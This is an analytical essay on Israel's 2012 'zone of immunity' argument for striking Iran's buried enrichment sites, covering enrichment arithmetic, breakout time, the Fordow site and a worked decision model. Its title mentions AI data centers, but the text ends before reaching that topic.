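# The "zone of immunity": Israel's case for striking Iran's buried enrichment sites early, and its bearing on AI data centers

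## Iran's enrichment program and the Fordow site up to 2012

Ehud Barak, Israel's defense minister in 2011 and 2012, used the phrase "zone of immunity" for the stage at which an attack could no longer significantly delay Iran's nuclear program. He argued that Iran would reach that stage within about a year as it buried its plants, spread out its materials and gained experience, so Israel could not put off deciding whether to attack.

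Iran describes the program as civilian. American intelligence agencies judged in 2012 that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel*, a briefing for members of Congress. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was less sure of Iran's purposes. In its report of 30 August 2012, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the agency called credible the information that Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear explosive in a structured program before the end of 2003, and added that some of this work might still be going on. The dispute in 2012 was over the capability Iran was building at its declared enrichment plants, which IAEA inspectors could visit and kept under surveillance.

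### Enrichment and the distance to a bomb

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist John Holdren, describes how centrifuges do this. A rotor spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound, at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and concentrate toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many in a cascade, in which each centrifuge passes the richer gas forward and the poorer gas back.

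Three enrichment levels matter in Iran's case. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, and Iran's main product is enriched to about 3.5%. Some research reactors, including an old one in Tehran, use fuel enriched to nearly 20%. Weapon designers want 90% or more.

In terms of effort, 20% is a very late stage, though it looks like an early one on that scale. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, shows why. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Reaching 5% requires removing 860 of the other atoms, reaching 20% requires removing another 105, and getting from there to roughly 90% requires removing only 27 more.

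Counting atoms gives the intuition but not the exact cost. Engineers measure that in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns $F$ kilograms of feed into $P$ kilograms of product and $W$ kilograms of depleted waste, called tails, with uranium-235 fractions $x_f$, $x_p$ and $x_w$. The work, in the standard formula that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*, is

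$$\text{SWU} = W\,V(x_w) + P\,V(x_p) - F\,V(x_f), \qquad V(x) = (1-2x)\,\ln\frac{1-x}{x},$$

and since no uranium-235 disappears on the way, the feed per kilogram of product is

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_p - x_w}{x_f - x_w}.$$

Enriching natural uranium (0.711% U-235) to 90% takes about 193 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of product, assuming tails of 0.3%. Enriching it to 20% takes about 38. A plant needs 0.897/0.197, or about 4.6, kilograms of 20% uranium to make one kilogram of 90% uranium, and producing those 4.6 kilograms already took about 174.5 SWU, or 90% of the total. For 3.5% uranium, the share is a little under two-thirds.

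| Feed | Feed needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Work left | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 193 SWU | 0% |
| 3.5% uranium | 28 kg | 122 SWU | 71 SWU | 63% |
| 20% uranium | 4.6 kg | 174.5 SWU | 18.5 SWU | 90% |

The exact shares vary slightly with the assumed tails assay, but Holdren's example (5% uranium as feed for 93%) gives 71%, close to NTI's 70%.

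This arithmetic underlies breakout time, the time a state would need, once it decided, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time depends on how much uranium the state has, how far it has already enriched it, and how many centrifuges it can run. According to Holdren, an implosion bomb, the more efficient type, needs 20 to 25 kilograms of 93% uranium, and Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, produces 0.8 to 1 SWU a year. A plant with 2,140 such machines, the number at Fordow in August 2012, each delivering 1 SWU a year, could produce 25 kilograms of 90% uranium in about two years and three months from natural uranium, ten months from 3.5% uranium, or less than three months from 20% uranium. These figures are idealized because they assume ample feed and no time lost in rearranging the cascades. Still, the shorter time from 20% uranium explains why a few dozen kilograms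 of it could alarm people who had tolerated several tonnes of 3.5% uranium for years.

Breakout time has limits as a measure. It matters only if a government decides to build a bomb, as NTI's *Nuclear 101* points out, and weapons-grade uranium is still some way from a weapon. Shashank Joshi, in RUSI's *What is the zone of immunity?*, a 2012 analysis for a London defense institute, allowed another year or so to make a usable device and longer for a missile warhead. (He also uses "breakout" for the time to a finished bomb, which makes his figures longer than those of writers who stop at the uranium.)

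### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's first and larger enrichment plant is at Natanz, south of Tehran. American, British and Israeli intelligence services found it in 2002, according to Ronen Bergman's *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012), the New York Times article that made Barak's phrase widely known. By August 2012 the IAEA counted 9,156 centrifuges in the cascades Iran was feeding at the main plant, though some may not have been working. Iran had produced 6,876 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 5% or less, and a small pilot plant at the same site had been making 20% material since February 2010. The main centrifuge halls at Natanz are also underground, but only eight meters below the surface, according to *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022).

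The Fordow site is a set of tunnels inside a mountain about 20 kilometers north of the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA on 21 September 2009 that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain, whose intelligence services had already found the site, revealed it publicly. IAEA inspectors visited at the end of October. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), they saw a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with no centrifuges yet but room for 16 cascades, or about 3,000 centrifuges.

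Iranian officials told the inspectors in writing that Natanz was among the targets others had threatened to attack, so the country's atomic energy organization had asked for a protected site for a "contingency enrichment plant", where enrichment could continue after a strike. By Iran's own account, then, Fordow was built to survive bombing, which bears directly on Barak's argument. This does not settle what else the site was for. A plant of 3,000 old centrifuges is small for a power program. By Holdren's figures, one large reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, and Fordow could have supplied perhaps 3,000.

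Iran and the IAEA also disagreed about when construction began. Iran said that work on the plant had started in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA said satellite pictures showed building at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. In 2018 Israel seized Iranian nuclear documents, and Albright, Pabian and Stricker, in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, concluded from them that Iran had begun the site as early as 2002 to make weapons-grade uranium, enough for one or two bombs a year. Iran denies this. Nobody outside Iran and perhaps a few intelligence services had these documents in 2012, so they cannot explain what Barak's audience believed then. But the IAEA had already criticized Iran seriously in 2009, saying that it should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it, and that the late admission left inspectors less confident that there were no others.

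Iran first declared Fordow as a plant for enriching uranium to up to 5%. It then changed the plan, and on 14 December 2011 it began feeding the first cascades there to produce uranium enriched to 20%. The plant had been operating for a month when Barak met Bergman in mid-January 2012.

In August 2012 the IAEA found 2,140 centrifuges installed at Fordow, about twice as many as in May, but only 696 were enriching, the same number as before the expansion. In November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*, Fordow reached its full complement of 2,784 centrifuges, and still only 696 were enriching. The plant therefore had a large reserve of capacity that Iran could presumably switch on but had not.

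By August 2012 Iran had produced 189.4 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium, about two-thirds of it at the Natanz pilot plant and the rest at Fordow. Iran had sent 96.3 kilograms of this, just over half, to be converted into an oxide for reactor fuel. Joshi notes that this step was reversible but made the material much harder to use in a weapon. Iran had diluted another 1.6 kilograms, which left 91.4 kilograms in the form that centrifuges can enrich further. Collina and Kimball (2012), in *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran*, noted that this stock had hardly changed since May.

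All these weights are for uranium hexafluoride, which is only about two-thirds uranium. The 91.4 kilograms therefore contained about 62 kilograms of uranium. At 4.6 kilograms of feed per kilogram of product, that would yield between 13 and 14 kilograms enriched to 90%, too little for one bomb by Holdren's measure. If Iran had converted none of its stock, the full 189.4 kilograms would have yielded about 28 kilograms, enough for one bomb under the same idealized assumptions. Bergman's article gave a higher requirement of about 500 pounds (227 kilograms) of 20% material, and by that estimate Iran would not have had enough even without the conversion. Iran's decision to turn uranium into reactor fuel affected its breakout time in the summer of 2012 a good deal more than the thousand new centrifuges, which stood idle.

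The depth of the halls is less certain than newspaper accounts of the time suggest. Bergman gave an Israeli intelligence estimate of 220 feet (67 meters), and Joshi wrote of an estimated 80 meters. Katz's *Barak*, a Jerusalem Post report on Barak's speech at the Herzliya security conference in early 2012, put the depth at "close to 100 meters". None of the three writers cites a measurement to support his figure. Later press reports have not narrowed the range much. Israel Hayom's *The monster in the mountain* (2025) gives 80 to 90 meters. The difference between 67 and 100 meters of cover could decide whether a given bomb reaches the halls, so any confident claim in 2012 that Fordow was or was not within reach depended on a figure the public could not check.

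### What an air attack on Fordow would have to do

To destroy the centrifuge halls, an attacker has to get a bomb through most of the rock above them before it explodes, or set it off close enough for the shock to bring down the roof or wreck the machines. In 2012 it was unclear whether any conventional bomb could do this at Fordow. The National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, wrote that "no one knows for sure" and published a collection of papers on decades of American work on underground targets.

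An attacker could instead cut off the halls without striking them. A mountain plant needs tunnels for people, equipment and uranium, and the tunnel entrances are much easier to hit than the halls. It also needs electricity and cooling. In 2009 the inspectors noted a utilities building at Fordow with transformers and water chillers. Power failures can seriously damage centrifuges. Bergman cites Iranian press reports of an incident at Natanz in April 2006, when two transformers blew up and 50 centrifuges were ruined.

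If the halls collapse, Iran loses the machines and perhaps the uranium inside, and must build or find replacements and somewhere to put them. Everything inside may survive if only the entrances collapse, and the delay then lasts as long as the digging. Rafi Eitan, a veteran of Israel's foreign intelligence service and a former cabinet minister, thought Israel could collapse only the entrances. He told Bergman that when colleagues in government spoke of a three-year delay, he had answered that Iran would rebuild the entrances in three months.

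Eitan's three-month figure was rhetorical, and he also opposed the attack for other reasons. An attacker that can watch the site can also bomb the crews digging out a blocked tunnel, so the length of the delay depends on whether the attacker is willing to return, perhaps many times. Destroying the halls would not guarantee a long delay either. Iran installed 1,076 centrifuges at Fordow between May and August 2012, which suggests that it could refit a plant of this size within several months if it had machines in storage and an undamaged hall. Iran would also still know how to build more centrifuges after either kind of attack.

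Writers of the time also disagreed about what to call such an attack. Bergman's article uses "pre-emptive" and Joshi's uses "preventive". The words are often used interchangeably, but a pre-emptive strike answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may develop later. An Israeli attack in 2012 would have been preventive, since Iran had no nuclear weapon and, by the American assessment, had not decided to build one. Under the law of self-defense, the case for striking first is much weaker when no attack is imminent. The distinction also matters for Barak's reasoning, because he based his deadline on the expected loss of a military option, not on any sign that Iran was about to attack.

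Israelis had in mind the precedents of their own air strikes, which destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and, in 2007, what Israel identified as a reactor under construction in Syria.

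## What "zone of immunity" meant

The reactors that Israel bombed in 1981 and 2007 each stood at one known place, but Pollack (2012) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that when nobody is watching closely, a state can set up a new centrifuge plant quickly, quietly and almost anywhere. Barak used "zone of immunity" for the stage at which bombing a centrifuge program would no longer achieve much, though he explained the phrase differently from one interview to the next.

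### Barak's own wordings

On 20 November 2011 Barak told CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2011) that it would take "probably three quarters", rather than two or three years, before "no one can do anything practically about it". He said Iran was entering the zone by adding redundancy and spreading its program over many more sites. He and Zakaria talk over each other at that point in the broadcast, but The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*, which drew on CNN's advance transcript, ends his sentence with "many more hidden elements". He did not mention depth or Fordow, which began enriching three and a half weeks later.

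Bergman's article two months later added know-how and materials to the definition. AIJAC's *Israel and the Iranian nuclear issue* (2012), a bulletin from an Australian advocacy group, reprints much of the article. In Bergman's paraphrase, the zone was the point at which Iran's accumulated knowledge, experience, raw materials and equipment, and its distribution of material among underground sites, meant that an attack "could not derail the nuclear project". Quoted directly, Barak said that within the coming year no "surgical means" would bring about "a significant delay", and that this would be as true for Europe and the United States as for Israel. Two days after the article came out, he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos of a zone where "practically no surgical operation could block them", a remark that TIME's *Quotes of the Day* (2012) printed.

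The idea that immunity meant only burial came mostly from reporters. Writing about Barak's speech at the Herzliya conference in February, Katz said the program would soon be "too heavily fortified" for a strike to succeed, and linked this to Fordow. Another report of the speech, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Barak himself as saying only that Iran was nearing a stage "which may render any physical strike as impractical". Similarly, after Barak addressed the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee in December 2011, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran 'zone of immunity' resonating with world* described the zone, in its own words, as the point at which Iran would have moved everything it needed for a weapon further underground, out of reach of Israeli weapons. Barak certainly worried about Fordow, and Katz adds that he had earlier said no conventional strike could destroy it. But when Barak himself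 listed what immunity consisted of, protection was one item among several.

His demands in April suggest what he thought was moving Iran toward the zone. On CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2012) he asked that Iran stop enriching uranium to 20%, send all of its 20% uranium and all but a few hundred kilograms of its 3.5% uranium out of the country, close Fordow, and accept tighter inspections. Only the demand about Fordow concerned burial. He also said of the time left that "Every quarter it becomes shorter by a quarter", as it would if the deadline were fixed.

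By July he was describing the zone more loosely. He told TIME (2012) that entering it was "a process", not like being in or out of a room, and that the chance of causing a significant delay grew more remote each quarter. The three quarters he had given in November were nearly over. Asked how long remained, he repeated what he had said several months before, that it was not weeks and not years. A gradual process is more realistic than a date, since uranium and machines accumulate bit by bit, but it also meant that nobody could show that the deadline had passed.

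Barak was least consistent about the United States. In the TIME interview, he said that neither Israel nor America would be able to stop Iran by a surgical operation. On 30 July he told CNN's *The Situation Room* (2012) that Iran was accumulating enriched uranium, centrifuges, sites and "better protection" until it reached a point beyond which Israel "might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation". He added that the United States could do more. In August PBS (2012) quoted him as saying that "probably not even America" could block Iran surgically. That month the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published an interview with an unnamed "decision-maker", whom Common Dreams (2012) identified as Barak. *Barak and Barack* (Rosenthal, 2012) quotes this official as saying that Iran was not yet approaching immunity from the Americans, because they had much larger bombers and bombs and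 could repeat the operation many times.

Most of these statements are consistent if Iran was moving out of Israel's reach first and out of America's later. Bergman reported estimates of nine months for Israel and 15 for America. The remark to Bergman that everybody would lose the option within a year does not quite fit.

### Four blanks to fill

A usable definition has to settle four things that Barak left open or changed: who attacks, by what means, to what effect, and for how long. Let $d(A, M, t)$ be the delay that attacker $A$ would cause by striking with means $M$ at time $t$, that is, how much later Iran could have a bomb than if nobody had attacked. Let $D$ be the shortest delay that the attacker would count as a success. Iran is in the zone of immunity when

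$$d(A, M, t) < D.$$

The window is closing if $d$ falls over time, and it has closed once $d$ drops below $D$. A stronger attacker has a larger $d$ and therefore more time. An attacker who insists on a long delay has less time than one with the same bombs who would settle for a short delay.

The meaning of "immunity" depends as much on the kind of attack as on who carries it out. Barak nearly always said "surgical", which suggests one short, precise air operation rather than an invasion or a campaign lasting months. This partly explains the confusion about the United States. "Not even America" could be true if the bombing lasted a single night, but false if the air force returned whenever Iran started to rebuild.

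Joshi objected in his RUSI analysis that Bergman's word "derail" has no specific meaning. If it means ending the program, Iran was already immune. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in August 2012 that an Israeli attack would "clearly delay but probably not destroy" the program. If it means delaying the program, someone has to specify how long the delay would be. Joshi is right about Bergman's wording. Barak's own phrase, "significant delay", rules out the first meaning but doesn't specify the length of the delay.

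He came closer to one at an event at Brookings (2017), a Washington research institute. Asked how long a strike would have worked for, he said that in the early years it might have delayed Iran by "technically three years probably". Bergman had reported in 2012 that Israel believed its aircraft could set the program back by three to five years. Three years is therefore a reasonable value for $D$, but it is an inference from the delay Barak thought a strike could cause, and he never said that he would have called off a strike expected to cause a delay of only two years.

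The table shows how much depends on the blanks. Every row describes the same program in the same month.

| Attacker and means | Delay required | In the zone in August 2012? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, from the air | Permanent | Yes, by Dempsey's assessment |
| Israel, one operation | Three years | Disputed: not quite yet for Barak, already for Eitan |
| Israel, one operation | A few weeks | Probably not, even on Eitan's view |
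| United States, repeated operations | Three years | No, according to the official in Haaretz |

Immunity can be temporary. Iran could be taken out of the zone by a heavier bomb, better intelligence about the tunnels, or an agreement under which it dismantled equipment.

### What the zone is not

Writers at the time conflated the phrase with several others. Foreign Policy's *What’s new in the latest speculation over Israel attacking Iran* (2012) labeled Barak's warning "Point of no return". Zakaria had used those words with Barak in November 2011, and Barak answered, "Not in the sense of having a nuclear device." Iran could be in the zone without having a bomb, having enough uranium for one, or having decided to build one. It could also leave the zone, and would have done so by meeting the demands Barak made in April.

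Threshold capability, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having built one, is also separate from immunity. A state with a large stock of 20% uranium and thousands of centrifuges in a surface building is on the threshold but easy to bomb. A state with a few hundred old centrifuges under a mountain and hardly any uranium is far from the threshold but may be hard to bomb. Breakout time measures how near a state is to the threshold but doesn't by itself measure what an attack would achieve.

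Barak told CNN in July 2012 that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a nuclear weapon because he believed that foreign intelligence services had penetrated his government, would learn of the order and might then attack. According to Barak, Khamenei therefore meant to become immune to attack first and decide about the bomb afterward. Barak had said much the same in April, according to CNN's *Israeli Defense Minister*, when he called the fear of an American response "the only reason" that Khamenei had not given the order. He offered no evidence for this claim about Khamenei's motives in either interview. It fits the facts of 2012, but so does the possibility that Khamenei did not want a bomb or had not made up his mind.

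The zone of immunity differs from a red line, which is an act that one state declares it will answer with force. A red line is useful only if force would still succeed after the other side crosses it, and the zone begins where force stops succeeding. A government that feared the zone would therefore have to draw its red line short of it, although The Media Line, a news agency, described the zone itself as Israel's red line. American officials had treated an order from Khamenei to build a weapon as the event to watch for. Zenko argued in *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?* that if Khamenei would never give the order while he was vulnerable, that line no longer existed, and any attack would be aimed at a latent capability behind an "ill-defined" zone.

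### Three test cases

Fordow was a deep but empty hall in October 2009, when inspectors found tunnels and no centrifuges. Even if no bomb could reach the hall, Iran's program was not immune then, because everything it needed for enrichment was elsewhere, much of it at Natanz under eight meters of cover. Still, if a state has centrifuges in storage, an empty hall shortens the delay caused by an attack on other sites. Rogers (2012), in *Iran*, a briefing for the Oxford Research Group, concluded that Fordow was a core part of Iran's ability to recover after an attack, which agrees with Iran's own description of it as a contingency plant. The hall therefore contributes to immunity only if the state also has spare centrifuges and uranium that the attacker has missed.

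If a shallow plant has a hidden duplicate, an attacker can destroy the known plant completely and cause almost no delay. Neither the plant's depth nor the size of the bomb matters, so the United States is no better placed than Israel. The immunity lasts until somebody finds the second plant. Barak's "hidden elements" fit this case, and the danger was real, since Iran had built Fordow in secret before Western intelligence services found it. Carnegie Endowment (2014), in an analysis of American policy, argued that states seeking a bomb typically "sneak out" through secret facilities rather than dash for one at declared sites. But a hidden duplicate is a poor reason to bomb the known plant sooner, because the attack comes too late if the duplicate already exists and gives Iran a strong reason to build one if it doesn't.

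If an attacker can repeatedly block the entrances to a deep plant, the centrifuges survive, and each strike delays enrichment only until workers clear the tunnels. By Eitan's rough figure, that takes three months, so an attacker would need about twelve strikes, each made once the digging was finished, to cause a three-year delay. The plant is therefore immune only to an attacker who can't keep returning. According to Bergman, Israeli aircraft would have had to fly about 1,000 miles and refuel in the air each time. The need to repeat that trip largely explains why the official in Haaretz stressed the American ability to repeat the operation.

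### What was changing at Fordow

The window could be closing only if something was reducing the delay an attack could cause. Joshi found that people who spoke of the zone usually had three developments in mind and seldom distinguished them: the hardening of Fordow, the growing stock of enriched uranium, and the growing number of centrifuges. Only hardening directly protects anything, and he saw almost no evidence, beyond a few unsourced lines in news reports, that Iran was making Fordow stronger. The mountain was as thick in August 2012 as in January, so its thickness could not explain why Iran would have been closer to immunity.

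Pollack thought the immediate cause of Barak's alarm was that Iran was moving its higher-level enrichment from an above-ground building at Natanz into Fordow. The depth of the hall at Fordow hadn't changed, but Iran was filling it with centrifuges that an attack on the softer sites would miss. Fordow had no centrifuges in late 2009, 38% of its full complement in May 2012, 77% in August and all of it in November.

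Suppose that Israel had destroyed everything at Natanz but failed to reach the halls at Fordow. On the idealized figures used earlier (1 SWU a year per machine), a full Fordow, with 2,784 centrifuges, could have turned 3.5% uranium into 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in just under eight months, provided that enough feed had survived and Iran could still use the tunnels. If Fordow had been empty, Iran would first have had to find and install centrifuges somewhere. So Barak was pointing to a real process, but it ended when the plant became full in November 2012. After that, Iran could move further toward immunity only with better centrifuges, more uranium or new sites.

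Joshi doubted a related argument, that a larger program can absorb an attack because more of it survives. He reasoned that an attacker would have to plan on destroying nearly everything in Fordow, since a half-successful raid would leave a "bombed, embittered Iran" with almost enough capability to make weapons-grade uranium. Another 1,076 centrifuges would not change whether the plant survived, because that depended on whether the bombs reached the halls. This reasoning is persuasive about Fordow alone, though Joshi acknowledged that the public evidence did not permit an accurate assessment. It is less persuasive about the program as a whole, because an attack might well succeed at one site and fail at another.

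The only other way centrifuges affect immunity is through speed. With a shorter breakout time, Iran might finish enriching before anyone attacked, or move its uranium to a secret site and finish there. Joshi noted that this would pre-empt an attack rather than withstand one, and he thought Iran was nowhere near able to do it. Inspectors visited often, sometimes at two hours' notice. Iran was using only its old, slow centrifuge model, and converting 20% uranium into reactor fuel slowed it further. Its breakout time was months, and he thought inspectors would detect a dash for a bomb well before then. If Iran expelled inspectors or diverted material openly, it would almost certainly face a military campaign led by the United States, which could do far more damage than Israel.

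These points covered everything on Bergman's list except know-how. The Wall Street Journal had reported in August 2012 that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the alleged head of Iran's weapons program until 2003, was back at work. Joshi accepted that weapons research could bring a bomb nearer, but saw no sign that it had done so to the necessary degree. He added that the news of Fakhrizadeh's return showed how closely outsiders could follow the program. He concluded that until somebody defined the zone much better, it was primarily a rhetorical device, useful among other things for persuading allies to tighten sanctions. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the episode in the Texas National Security Review, describes the deep concern that Israel's warnings caused in Washington.

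### Breakout against detection and response

Joshi's article also contains the best reply to it. He allowed that Iran would be entering the zone if its breakout time fell below the time that others needed to detect the attempt and respond. In symbols, with $T_b$ for breakout, $T_d$ for detection and $T_r$ for response, the condition is

$$T_b < T_d + T_r.$$

In this version, more centrifuges and more uranium matter because both reduce $T_b$. It also explains why a finished breakout would be hard to reverse, since bombers can find an enrichment plant but 25 kilograms of metal could be anywhere in the country.

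Estimates of $T_b$ in 2012 varied widely. In June, *The Iranian Nuclear Program* (Zarif 2012), a set of estimates from the American Enterprise Institute, put the time to produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium at 7.8 months at Fordow and one month at Natanz. By September, Zarif had cut these to 4.3 months and three weeks. He also estimated that Natanz could produce 15 kilograms, which might be enough for a more advanced design, in one week. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that specializes in such calculations, was much less alarmed. Its shortest estimates that autumn were 2 to 2.3 months, according to USIP's *Iran's Enrichment Pace*, and even these included 20% enriched uranium that Iran was due to convert. The institute judged that Iran could not break out in the next year without being detected.

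Inspectors would probably have detected enrichment to weapons grade quickly. Pollack described them as almost continuously present at Fordow, and cited the Pentagon's view that there would be "sufficient time" to detect such enrichment at any declared site and act. Later in the dispute, an American official quoted by International Crisis Group was less confident. The official said that inspectors came in person only about once a week and that Iran was not good about keeping cameras on, so a short enough breakout could fall within the "margin of error".

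The response time is harder to estimate because it depends on the kind of response. Renewed sanctions might take years to work. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing *Dismantling Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), one senator doubted that even a year's warning would be enough, since the only option left by then would likely be military. Aircraft already in the region could strike within days of an order, but a president would first have to believe the evidence and decide to give that order.

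Suppose detection took one week and response two. To finish within those three weeks at Fordow, Iran would have needed about 8,000 of its old centrifuges, nearly three times what the plant could hold, or a smaller number of better ones. It would also have needed some 170 kilograms of 20% uranium hexafluoride, but had only 91.4 kilograms available in August 2012. Iran was therefore well short of immunity in this sense at Fordow. Estimates for Natanz differ. On Zarif's figures, Iran could have produced 25 kilograms there in about three weeks and 15 kilograms in less. On the institute's figures, Iran's opponents would have had weeks to spare. If Zarif was right, the danger was at Natanz, the shallow plant, and Barak overlooked it by focusing on Fordow.

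Two further considerations made a dash less attractive than the inequality suggests. First, Pollack cites the Iran specialist Patrick Clawson, who expected Iran to wait until it could build quite a few warheads, since a single bomb would hardly be worth the risk, and this multiplies the enrichment required. Second, Iran would still have to turn the uranium into a weapon. Seed Daily's *Iran could make the bomb within 10 months* reported that David Albright, who led the institute's work, told AFP this could take another eight to 10 months. US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that America would have about a year to act after an Iranian decision. The extra months are of little use to an attacker unless it has the intelligence to find the workshop where Iran is making the bomb, as well as the enrichment plants.

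A secret plant would change this calculation most. International Business Times' *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* describes a later report in which the same institute estimated that Iran might break out in one to two weeks if it had a covert plant and everything went well. Detection might then come only after the uranium was ready. Inspections are the main defense against this because they make it harder to divert feed or machines unnoticed. They also lengthen the warning at declared sites. Iran could remove these safeguards by expelling the inspectors, but Joshi thought that even a slight loss of visibility could trigger a preventive strike if Iran's breakout time was already short.

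## The argument for striking before immunity is reached

Even if Iran was about to become immune to an Israeli strike, that alone did not justify attacking first. A strike might fail, the war might turn out worse than an Iranian bomb, or sanctions might make a strike unnecessary. Barak allowed for this when he told Bergman in January 2012 that Israel had to answer yes to three sets of questions before it attacked, which he called "Israel's ability to act," "international legitimacy" and "necessity".

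According to Bergman's article in The New York Times, the questions about ability were whether Israel could damage Iran's nuclear sites badly enough to cause a major delay, and whether its army and people could withstand the counterattack. The question about legitimacy was whether Israel had open or tacit support for an attack, above all from America. On necessity, Barak asked whether Israel had exhausted every other way of containing the threat and, if so, whether this was its last opportunity to attack. Bergman reported that, for the first time since the threat emerged in the mid-1990s, at least some of Israel's most powerful leaders thought the answer to all of these questions was yes. The 14 members of the security cabinet would make the decision, and they had not yet voted.

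The necessity test's two conditions, last resort and last opportunity, can conflict. A government's last opportunity to strike may come before it knows whether the alternatives have failed. If Iran was going to become immune in the autumn of 2012 and sanctions needed until 2014 to work, Israel could not satisfy both conditions. Israeli officials tried to avoid this conflict by speeding up the alternatives. A senior security source told Bergman that sanctions had to be "brought to a culmination now, in order to exhaust that track".

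Put together, Barak's tests and his interviews give an argument with five premises:

1. Iran will probably build a bomb unless somebody stops it.
2. An Israeli strike now could delay the program significantly.
3. Soon no Israeli strike could.
4. For Israel, a nuclear-armed Iran would be worse than the war that a strike would start.
5. Israel cannot rely on anybody else to act later.

So Israel should strike before Iran becomes immune, unless something else has stopped the program by then.

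The argument has no separate premise about legitimacy because legitimacy mostly affects the consequences of a strike, which would be worse for Israel if it attacked against American wishes than with American support. The last premise reflects the fear that Israel would end up dependent on the United States for its defense against Iran. *Restraining an Ally* puts this fear at the center of the episode.

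The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the five premises. Even if all five are true, Israel might still do better to wait, because the premises leave out how likely the peaceful alternatives were to work and how much worse a nuclear Iran would be than the war.

### A worked example

We can use invented figures to see which disagreements matter. Suppose Israel would lose $L = 100$ units if Iran got a bomb, counting everything from lost freedom of action to the risk of nuclear war. Let $q = 0.9$ be the chance that Iran builds a bomb if nothing stops it, and let $c = 20$ be Israel's loss from a strike, including the retaliation. The chance $p$ that a strike prevents the bomb is 0.6 now and 0.1 later. Let $s = 0.3$ be the chance that sanctions, sabotage or diplomacy solve the problem while Israel waits.

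If Israel strikes now, it pays 20 for certain and runs a 40% risk that the strike fails, which leaves it facing the original expected loss of $qL = 90$:

$$c + (1-p)\,qL = 20 + 0.4 \times 90 = 56.$$

If Israel waits and the window stays open, there is a 30% chance that the problem goes away without a strike. Otherwise Israel strikes later, with the same loss of 56 as striking now, so the expected loss from waiting is $0.7 \times 56$, or about 39. As long as the window stays open, waiting is always better than striking now in this model, because a later strike is no worse and Israel may never have to fight.

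Now suppose the window closes, leaving a later strike with only a 10% chance of working. Striking then would bring an expected loss of $20 + 0.9 \times 90 = 101$, more than the 90 Israel would lose by doing nothing, so Israel would not strike. The expected loss from waiting is therefore $0.7 \times 90 = 63$. Striking now, with an expected loss of 56, becomes the better choice solely because the window closes. Iran's intentions, the harm of the bomb and the harm of a strike are the same as before.

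More generally, when waiting forfeits the option, Israel should strike now if

$$c + (1-p)\,qL < (1-s)\,qL, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad c < qL\,(p-s).$$

With these numbers the right-hand side is 27, so a strike costing 20 is justified. The term $p - s$ is how much a strike raises the chance of preventing the bomb, compared with waiting. If $p$ is no greater than $s$, no loss, however large, justifies a strike. That is easy to forget when a prime minister talks about his people living under "the shadow of annihilation", as Netanyahu did in March 2012.

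The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Striking now is better only if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bomb if nothing stops it ($q$) | 0.9 | above 0.67 |
| Chance that a strike works now ($p$) | 0.6 | above 0.52 |
| Chance that a strike works later | 0.1 | below 0.33 |
| Chance that waiting solves the problem ($s$) | 0.3 | below 0.38 |
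| Cost of a strike ($c$) | 20 | below 27 |
| Loss from an Iranian bomb ($L$) | 100 | above 74 |

A small change in the estimated chance of success reverses the conclusion. If the chance of success now is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the expected loss from a strike is 65 and Israel should wait. Nobody in 2012 could have estimated that chance to within a tenth, so sensible people could accept every premise and still disagree about what to do.

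The table also shows that it isn't enough to assume a nuclear Iran would be worse than the war. In this example, the bomb has to be about 3.7 times as bad as the strike to justify striking, because the strike is certain to harm Israel and only might prevent the bomb.

The window has to close a long way, too. If the later chance of success fell only to 0.4, waiting would cost about 52 and would still beat striking. It therefore mattered that Barak, by July, was describing immunity as a gradual process. A window that is merely narrowing may be a reason to prepare a strike without being a reason to launch it. (If Israel could rely on an ally with heavier bombs, the later chance of success would be the ally's, and might be well above a third.)

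The model assumes that a failed strike ends any chance of a peaceful solution, which counts against striking. If sanctions and diplomacy kept their 30% chance of success after a failed strike, the loss from striking now would be only about 45. The right assumption depends on whether the countries imposing sanctions would have stayed united after an Israeli attack, and nobody knew that in 2012.

### Why a promise of restraint would not have been enough

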